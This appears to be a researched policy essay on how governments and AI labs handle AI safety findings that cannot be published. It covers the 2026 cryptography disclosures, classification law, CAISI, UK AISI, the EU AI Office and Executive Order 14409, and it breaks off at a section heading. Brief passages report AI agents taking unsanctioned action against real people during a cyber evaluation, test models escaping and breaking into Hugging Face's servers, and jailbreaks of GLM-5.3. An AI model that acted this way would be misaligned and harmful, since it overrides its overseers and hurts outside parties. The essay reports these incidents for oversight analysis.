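# Institutional homes for AI safety work that cannot be published

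## Which AI safety findings have to stay restricted, and by what rules?

AI safety research is the study of what AI models can do, how they fail, and how to keep them from doing harm. Researchers publish most of it, but they cannot publish some findings, because a careful account of how a model helps build a weapon would give readers some help in building it, and a list of safeguards that fail would help people get past them. Such findings are restricted results, meaning that their full content may go only to named or authorised readers, whatever the legal reason. Somebody still has to do the research, keep the results secure, and persuade people who will never see the results that they are correct.

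### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates from eavesdroppers and forgers. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be impossible to solve in a reasonable time. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to different mathematics. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms.

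By then, the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could unlock encryption. They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not tell whether every lab complied. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, all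 three did, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November.

The public warnings began on 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of algorithms meant to withstand even a quantum computer. It said that, in addition to the old worry about quantum computers, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US cyber offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography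 at Florida Atlantic University, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a discovery and called it new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The Financial Times identified the two labs the same day, and the labs confirmed its account that Saturday, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

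A second finding complicated matters. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and had handled it much as scientists ordinarily would. It showed the results to a panel of outside cryptographers and to the government, then released them publicly (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Anyone can check that judgement against the published papers.

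Outsiders had only testimony that the withheld finding existed, from two companies, three US offices and a British agency. That is decent evidence that the labs found something, but it is weaker than six independent accounts would be, because the British heard it from the Americans, who heard it from the companies. Outsiders could check very little else. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discovery only weakens the assumptions behind the affected algorithms or breaks the algorithms completely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for the civilian cryptography standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, but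 Soghoian points out that it seems to have been talking about the published lattice work. The companies addressed this two days later, when they said that the new standards do not share the weaknesses.

So people guessed at what the discovery was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, drew his guess from the NSA's guidance, in a post quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The agency had flagged 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large part of the web, and had not mentioned a leap in quantum computing, so he concluded that the discovery was probably an attack on those curves that runs on ordinary computers. He may well be right, but Matishak and Martin report that the government does not approve the listed methods for its most sensitive systems anyway, which could also explain the list. Matthew Prince, who runs the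 internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the older RSA system was affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everyone was reading too much into the advisories. As Soghoian understands it, the people who could have settled the question were sworn to secrecy.

It is also hard to say what law, if any, kept them quiet. According to Geo News, the NSA was weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The agency's legal authority to impose them is unclear, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026). On 8 December the NSA told Lotz that it was "not slowing down advances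 in technology" and was helping the labs defend themselves against foreign spies (*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The sentences Lotz quotes neither confirm nor deny that the agency asked for a pause.

### Four kinds of restricted finding

Secrecy in AI safety work has four causes. It helps to distinguish them because they differ in how long they last and how much researchers can still publish.

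Hazardous content is information that does damage in the wrong hands, such as the design of a weapon, a working exploit (a method that actually breaks into a system), or a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. The withheld cryptographic attack is another example. Some hazardous content, unlike a recipe for a pathogen, becomes less dangerous over time. Once the world has moved to post-quantum algorithms, an attack on the old ones will threaten little beyond the encrypted traffic that adversaries are already recording to read later.

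Test material may be harmless in itself, but it loses its value once people know it. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 questions to test whether a model understands how to grow a dangerous virus. If the questions reach the internet, they will probably end up in training data, and a later model may score well only because it has seen the answers. A developer could also train its model to refuse those 300 questions and nothing else. The evaluator can usually publish the score and withhold the questions, but readers then have to take the quality of the questions on trust.

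Company secrets include training methods, the design of safeguards, the abilities of unreleased models, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic and OpenAI gave no separate reason for withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Withholding the dates keeps rivals from working out how capable an unreleased model was in a given month, whether or not the companies intended this.

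Testers may also need state secrets to judge a model's answers. To grade a model's description of a nuclear weapon component, a tester has to know how the real component works. Confirming that the answer is correct can then reveal a secret, even if the model pieced the answer together from library books. The standard for passing a test can also be secret. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA judges whether a model has passed a classified threshold of cyber capability, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model". The public can therefore learn that a model has passed without learning what the threshold is. Whitehouse's word "new" raises a similar problem because, as Soghoian remarks, only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses.

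### The rules that bind them

Most classified information in the United States falls under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official with the proper authority may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall under a listed subject, such as cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, or the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security. Readers need a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know.

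The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. An agency therefore may not classify an evaluation to hide that the model it bought did badly. But the ban depends on the official's motive, and an official can nearly always give another, acceptable reason. People already authorized to read the document are best placed to object. They can challenge its classification, and the order protects them from retribution for doing so. An outsider can request a declassification review, but has to know enough about the document to describe it.

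The order is also limited to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This makes the cryptography case awkward, because a proof that an Anthropic researcher wrote on Anthropic's computers, under no government contract, is hard to fit into any of those categories. The government can classify its own analysis of the proof. It can also hire the company, or require a clearance as a condition of continued cooperation, and the secrecy agreement then binds the researchers regardless of who wrote the proof. One of the sources in the Geo News report raised a similar possibility, that some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

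Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. No official has to classify it first, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The definition can also cover information that a private person generates and, presumably, information that a private company's model generates. The government pressed this reading in 1979, when it won an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together without access to classified documents. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no appeal court decided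 whether the theory is constitutional. Staff at an AI company who probe a model for bomb designs might therefore create Restricted Data by accident, and without clearances they could not tell that they had.

Controlled unclassified information carries much milder restrictions. It is government information that must be protected under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, and a reader needs a lawful government purpose but no clearance. A 2010 executive order created the system to replace the inconsistent labels agencies had been using. Agencies cannot invent their own categories, and the label alone does not exempt a record from release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

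An agency can refuse such a request under one of the Act's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as Restricted Data. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from companies. The Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly in 2019, holding that information qualifies at least where the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies used to rely on Exemption 2 to withhold documents that would help people get round the rules, but the Court confined that exemption to personnel matters in 2011. An unclassified bank of questions that government testers wrote themselves therefore has no obvious exemption, unless officials classify it or another statute protects it.

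Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority commit a crime. This protection does not depend on whether disclosure would make the public safer, so it can cover an alarming test result as well as a training method. An employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law, but many alarming results involve no violation.

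When a company works with a federal laboratory under a cooperative research and development agreement, the confidential commercial information it brings in stays confidential, with no fixed end date. The laboratory may also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years, even against a Freedom of Information request, if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. After five years, the model in question will probably be out of use and a finding about it of little interest to customers.

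Where none of these rules applies, withholding is voluntary, though employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements may back it up. On the public record, the cryptography findings were in this category in early December. Anthropic and OpenAI described the restrictions on access as their own, made in consultation with the government. US biosecurity advisers also relied on voluntary withholding in 2011, when they asked researchers to leave details out of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Its weakness is that it binds only the people who agree to it. Two labs found flaws separately, so a third might, and it need not be American. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and the companies made the same point less bluntly in their statement.

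When the government itself discovers a security flaw, the worry is instead that too much will stay secret. An internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, is meant to weigh telling the public about a flaw against keeping it for intelligence use. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

Some of these rules are different in Britain and the European Union. The UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, without weighing the public interest. This exemption covers Whitehouse's cyber centre, which is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies. Officials who examine models under the EU's AI Act must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, while member states remain responsible for national security.

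### The venues and three tests

Four sorts of institution can do restricted work on AI, and a fifth device is a way of reporting it:

- A government AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed in autumn 2026 with the new abbreviation CAISSI.
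- An intelligence agency, such as the NSA, gathers and guards secrets as its main business and has cleared staff already.
- A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a contractor-run body with a long-term tie to one US agency, its sponsor, and special access to that agency's data.
- A national laboratory belongs to the US Department of Energy, and in nearly every case a contractor runs it.
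- A classified annex is a secret supplement to a report, order or law whose main text is public.

Three tests help in choosing among them. The first is whether an expert who did not do the work can see enough of it to find a mistake. For classified work, that expert must be a cleared reviewer, someone with a security clearance who may read the work for that purpose.

Checking a result does not settle whether people who will never see it should believe it. The NSA's mathematicians could fully verify the cryptographic weaknesses and still fail to convince much of the field because, according to Soghoian, many cryptographers regard the agency as a malicious actor.

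An evaluator is captured when its findings bend towards the interests of whoever funds it, appoints its leaders or gives it access, and secrecy makes capture harder to notice. The cryptography case raises doubts about independence, because the companies that told the public there was no immediate threat also build the models that found the flaws, and the agency that advises Americans on which codes to trust also works to break codes.

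## How do government AI safety institutes hold results they cannot publish?

CAISI is part of NIST, the civilian standards agency, and cannot make anyone hand over a model. It learns about unreleased models only when developers agree to let it examine them, and this limits what it can tell the public.

### An evaluation at CAISI, step by step

The first step is a voluntary agreement with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, and both agreements were "ongoing" under updated terms in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May. The agreements cover testing before a model's release, further assessment after it, and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier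 AI National Security Testing*. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Developers frequently give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, rather than the version customers will get. When an ordinary model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have written the exploit. Testing without the safeguards shows whether it could, but the result is more sensitive because it describes what the model would do for someone who stole the weights or got past the refusals.

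Where the tests take place depends on what the testers need to know. The May agreements allow testing in classified settings, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models will be tested there. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and coordinating with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on others. CAISI probably runs the ordinary tests itself and works with the agencies that hold classified information when a test requires it.

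Those agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from across government that CAISI convenes. Its members may join in an evaluation, and they regularly comment on the work. This arrangement gives a small office access to expertise it could not afford to hire, but it also means that CAISI does not control everything in its files. If a weapons specialist marks an answer as correct after checking it against classified data, the agency that owns the data decides whether anyone may release the mark.

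CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer can fix the problem before release but is not obliged to. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements".

The last step is deciding what to make public. Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, so no statute requires the center to publish a result or specifies who decides. In practice, a company can object that a report exposes its secrets, another agency can object that it exposes classified information, and since June 2026 the White House can tell the center not to publish at all.

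By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, but NIST's list of the center's releases contains only a handful of reports on named models. Developers and officials presumably have the rest of the results.

### Publishing the score and keeping the questions

CAISI's published work gives an idea of how much it can say without giving away its tests. On 1 May 2026 it released a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

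Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used were not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test run by an outside foundation. DeepSeek scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 60% on PortBench and 46% and 63% on the restricted puzzles. DeepSeek also did much worse on hacking challenges that CAISI had assembled from a university's training platform. A good part of the evidence that DeepSeek was exaggerating therefore comes from questions that neither DeepSeek nor the public can inspect.

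Evaluators can detect that a model has learned well-known test questions only by using questions that have not circulated. CAISI also made its findings easier to believe by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results, and by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to show that it was running the model properly.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability, θᵢ, and each task *j* a difficulty, δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

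pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, at 1,260.

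A number like this suits restricted work because it reveals nothing about any single question, but outsiders cannot recompute it without the hidden results.

CAISI has also begun to write secret questions with a company. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the two sides worked under a cooperative research agreement announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The researchers were most surprised that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

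Scale published the overall results but withheld the test data so that models could not learn it. The arrangement may also have a legal advantage. A joint research agreement gives the government grounds to refuse Freedom of Information requests, and it may not have those grounds for questions its own staff wrote. The drawback is that a private firm that sells testing services then knows the government's questions.

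### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. The pause in publishing was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier. The order invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, and assigns the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency to build a classified cyber benchmark.

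The White House gave no fuller justification in the Journal's story, where its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". One can still make a reasonable case for a pause. Suppose CAISI publishes cyber scores of 60% for one model and 70% for another, and the government then treats only the second as a covered frontier model. Anyone who believes that the public and classified tests measure roughly the same thing can guess where the secret threshold lies. Officials who had just been told to set up a classified process therefore had some reason to pause the public one until they knew how the two would fit together. The Journal also linked the instruction to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and criminals can learn which model to try if the government reports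 that its safeguards fail.

This case supports a narrower restriction than the one officials ordered. The classified benchmark concerns cyber capability, so CAISI could have withheld its cyber scores and kept publishing the rest. Reports like the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro also don't contain exploits or recipes. Some officials gave the Journal a less flattering account, saying the order had simply given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

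Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's part in testing and called its expertise critical. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies themselves, and that CAISI's reports had shown American businesses the security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. This modest request leaves officials free to withhold whatever they can show to be dangerous.

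Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), was more concerned about propaganda. In a 13 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he complained that CAISI no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to study this censorship and, "as appropriate, publish" what it found. Khanna also asked Lutnick to give the specific justification for blocking the model reports by 1 September.

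The June instruction cannot fully explain the gap Khanna noticed, because CAISI's reports had apparently stopped covering censorship before then. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered it in September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* did so that December. But the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May 2026, published more than five weeks before the Journal's story, has no censorship results.

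### What CAISI has released since

CAISI stayed silent on Chinese models for about five weeks after the story. On 17 July it released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), in which it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared. The full 21-page report, also from NIST, covers capabilities, security and safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI followed with a joint report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 23 July. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a separate study of the model for Anthropic.

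CAISI has also kept publishing methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide, released on 24 November, on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.) The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

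NIST's list has no report devoted to an American model since June, and none from the year before June either. The last one listed is a joint test with the British institute from the Biden years, when CAISI still had its old name. Either officials blocked reports on American models that CAISI was preparing, or their instruction mostly confirmed what the center was already doing. An outsider cannot tell which, since the list would look the same either way.

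CAISI's reports still include some results for American models, because it needs something to compare the Chinese ones with. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the report gives a fair idea of what those models could do for an attacker who got past their defences, but its text does not name them. The May report on DeepSeek had named GPT-5.5 and given its scores.

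The difference between Chinese and American models is partly innocent, because CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download and so has nothing to keep confidential. Speed also matters. The Kimi K3 report appeared four days before the date by which Moonshot AI, the model's developer, planned to release the weights.

The danger of helping criminals explains much less. If that were the main concern, GLM-5.3 would be among the last models to publish results about. CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for a competitor of the developer, so it helps that the government tested the model too. Criminals might have found this out for themselves, and defenders needed the warning, but the same is true of many weaknesses in American models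 once those are on sale. Commercial confidentiality fits the pattern better. So does a preference for publishing unflattering results about foreign competitors, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The British institute

Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers and tests unreleased models by agreement, but it is much larger and closer to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. The institute works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

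That link gives a civilian institute access to people who know how real attacks work and which systems are exposed. It also keeps more of the institute's material from the public, because Britain's blanket exemption for intelligence material covers whatever GCHQ supplies.

UK AISI has nonetheless published more about closed American models than its American counterpart has. It tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos on hacking tasks and published their scores by name. On the hardest set, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, but no model broke into the industrial control system in a second simulation. The British government, one of America's closest intelligence partners, therefore considered the names and scores of two commercial products safe enough to publish.

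Institutes publish other results late or in bulk. When UK AISI published its scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it also drew on internal tests from 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results from tests that began in November 2023. Pooling results lets an institute show that models are getting better at, say, laboratory troubleshooting without exposing any one company's unreleased product, but readers cannot tell which company has the problem.

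UK AISI has also been open about its own failures. It disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation.

Some findings reach the public through system cards, the long accounts of a model's abilities and testing that developers usually publish when they release it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. Transformer treats this as a sign that UK AISI does the job better, and it may, with more than three times CAISI's staff. But developers decide what goes into their cards, and CAISI may have reported its findings through channels that the cards don't mention. If so, CAISI is getting less public credit than it deserves, and the public is hearing about fewer problems than the testers know of.

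### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office can require developers of general-purpose models to show it what it needs, under enforcement powers in the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

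Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential, which protects public and national security interests as well as companies' secrets. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. These limits should reassure companies, but deleting the data will make old findings harder to recheck.

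The duty has limits. Under the EU's general law on access to documents, anyone may ask for the Commission's records. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The American exemption for confidential business information has no such override. In principle, a European citizen therefore has a somewhat better chance of obtaining an alarming test result than an American does, although the Commission is the first to judge whether the public interest requires disclosure.

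The AI Office is weakest on state secrets, because the EU has no nuclear weapons or code-breaking agency of its own. To check a model's answer about a warhead, the office would have to borrow a French expert, and France might well refuse. The office's legal powers may also make companies more guarded. A developer can give CAISI a model without safeguards and face no legal consequences, but a regulator could use the same model as evidence against the developer. The AI Office can compel access to a model, but will find it harder to compel the informal help that testers often need from the engineers who built it.

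### Money, staff and standing

Reports of CAISI's budget differ, mainly because they count different things. ABC News gives $10 million a year, which matches what Congress appropriates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is to spend over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The two outlets' comparisons with Britain are fairly consistent. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI, which implies a little under $90 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on, since the loan runs out.

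CAISI has unusually good staff for its size. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for this kind of work, in a statement quoted by Nextgov/FCW, though software companies have an obvious reason to favor a tester that relies on their consent.

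That reliance is a serious weakness for restricted work. Only the few people who receive a secret result can act on it, and no law requires them to listen to CAISI. The developer also doesn't have to answer to customers, journalists and legislators, as it would if an alarming result were published. Transformer's account of the export controls that the administration imposed on Mythos and Fable in 2026 provides a discouraging example. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Yet the test results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over.

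CAISI's other weakness is that the executive branch sets its duties. Officials have renamed it twice and stopped its reports without needing a vote in Congress. Bills to establish it in law would make some of this harder, but for now officials can decide in private not to publish its findings.

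## What changes when an intelligence agency runs the tests?

In May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test AI models, according to a Washington Post story cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In June President Trump settled most of the argument in the intelligence agencies' favour with Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA decides which models are dangerously good at hacking. CAISI, which is part of a civilian agency, was already testing models for hacking ability.

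### Section 3, clause by clause

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary arrangement for using it (Section 3). The departments are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its cyber defence agency, which protects civilian government networks. They had to consult others, including NIST, CAISI's parent.

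Clause (a) directs them to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order doesn't describe the threshold. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would presumably fall below it.

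The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cyber defence agency and others from the Department of War. Read strictly, the sentence assigning this role covers only where the threshold lies, but journalists have read it as also covering which models pass. NIST must be consulted about the design but not about this decision, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in it.

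Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. In his June letter about CAISI, Senator Budd (2026) took this to be the NSA director's decision.

Under clause (b), the voluntary part, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose the "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that will get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

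Under clause (c), nothing in "this section" can be read as authorizing a compulsory licensing or approval scheme, but the clause does not limit the government's other powers. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The office lifted the controls on 30 June. Any developer deciding that summer whether to volunteer a model would have had this episode in mind.

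The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order itself to challenge the decision in court.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Protect Democracy quotes an official who conceded that the material was unclassified but saw no need to "broadcast" it to everyone.

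The next day officials went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. According to Fortune (2026), those present agreed to the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

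Outsiders know the contents from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered frontier model must be closed (the public cannot download it), state of the art, and a risk to national security. The document did not clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

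That timing leaves a gap, because a model can do harm before anyone plans to release it. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review in the month before release would probably have come too late. Keeping the developer's staff away from the model might also interrupt their safety tests, depending on how strictly officials apply the limit.

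Officials showed the companies the final text but let nobody scan or photograph it, so the companies are working largely from memory, according to sources in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source paraphrased the government's definition of a covered model as, roughly, "you know what I mean". Companies that missed the briefing know less, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that they might stay out of the scheme as a result.

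The NSA has been more open about what it wants. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said at a public event in August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

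### The lawsuit and the rejected models

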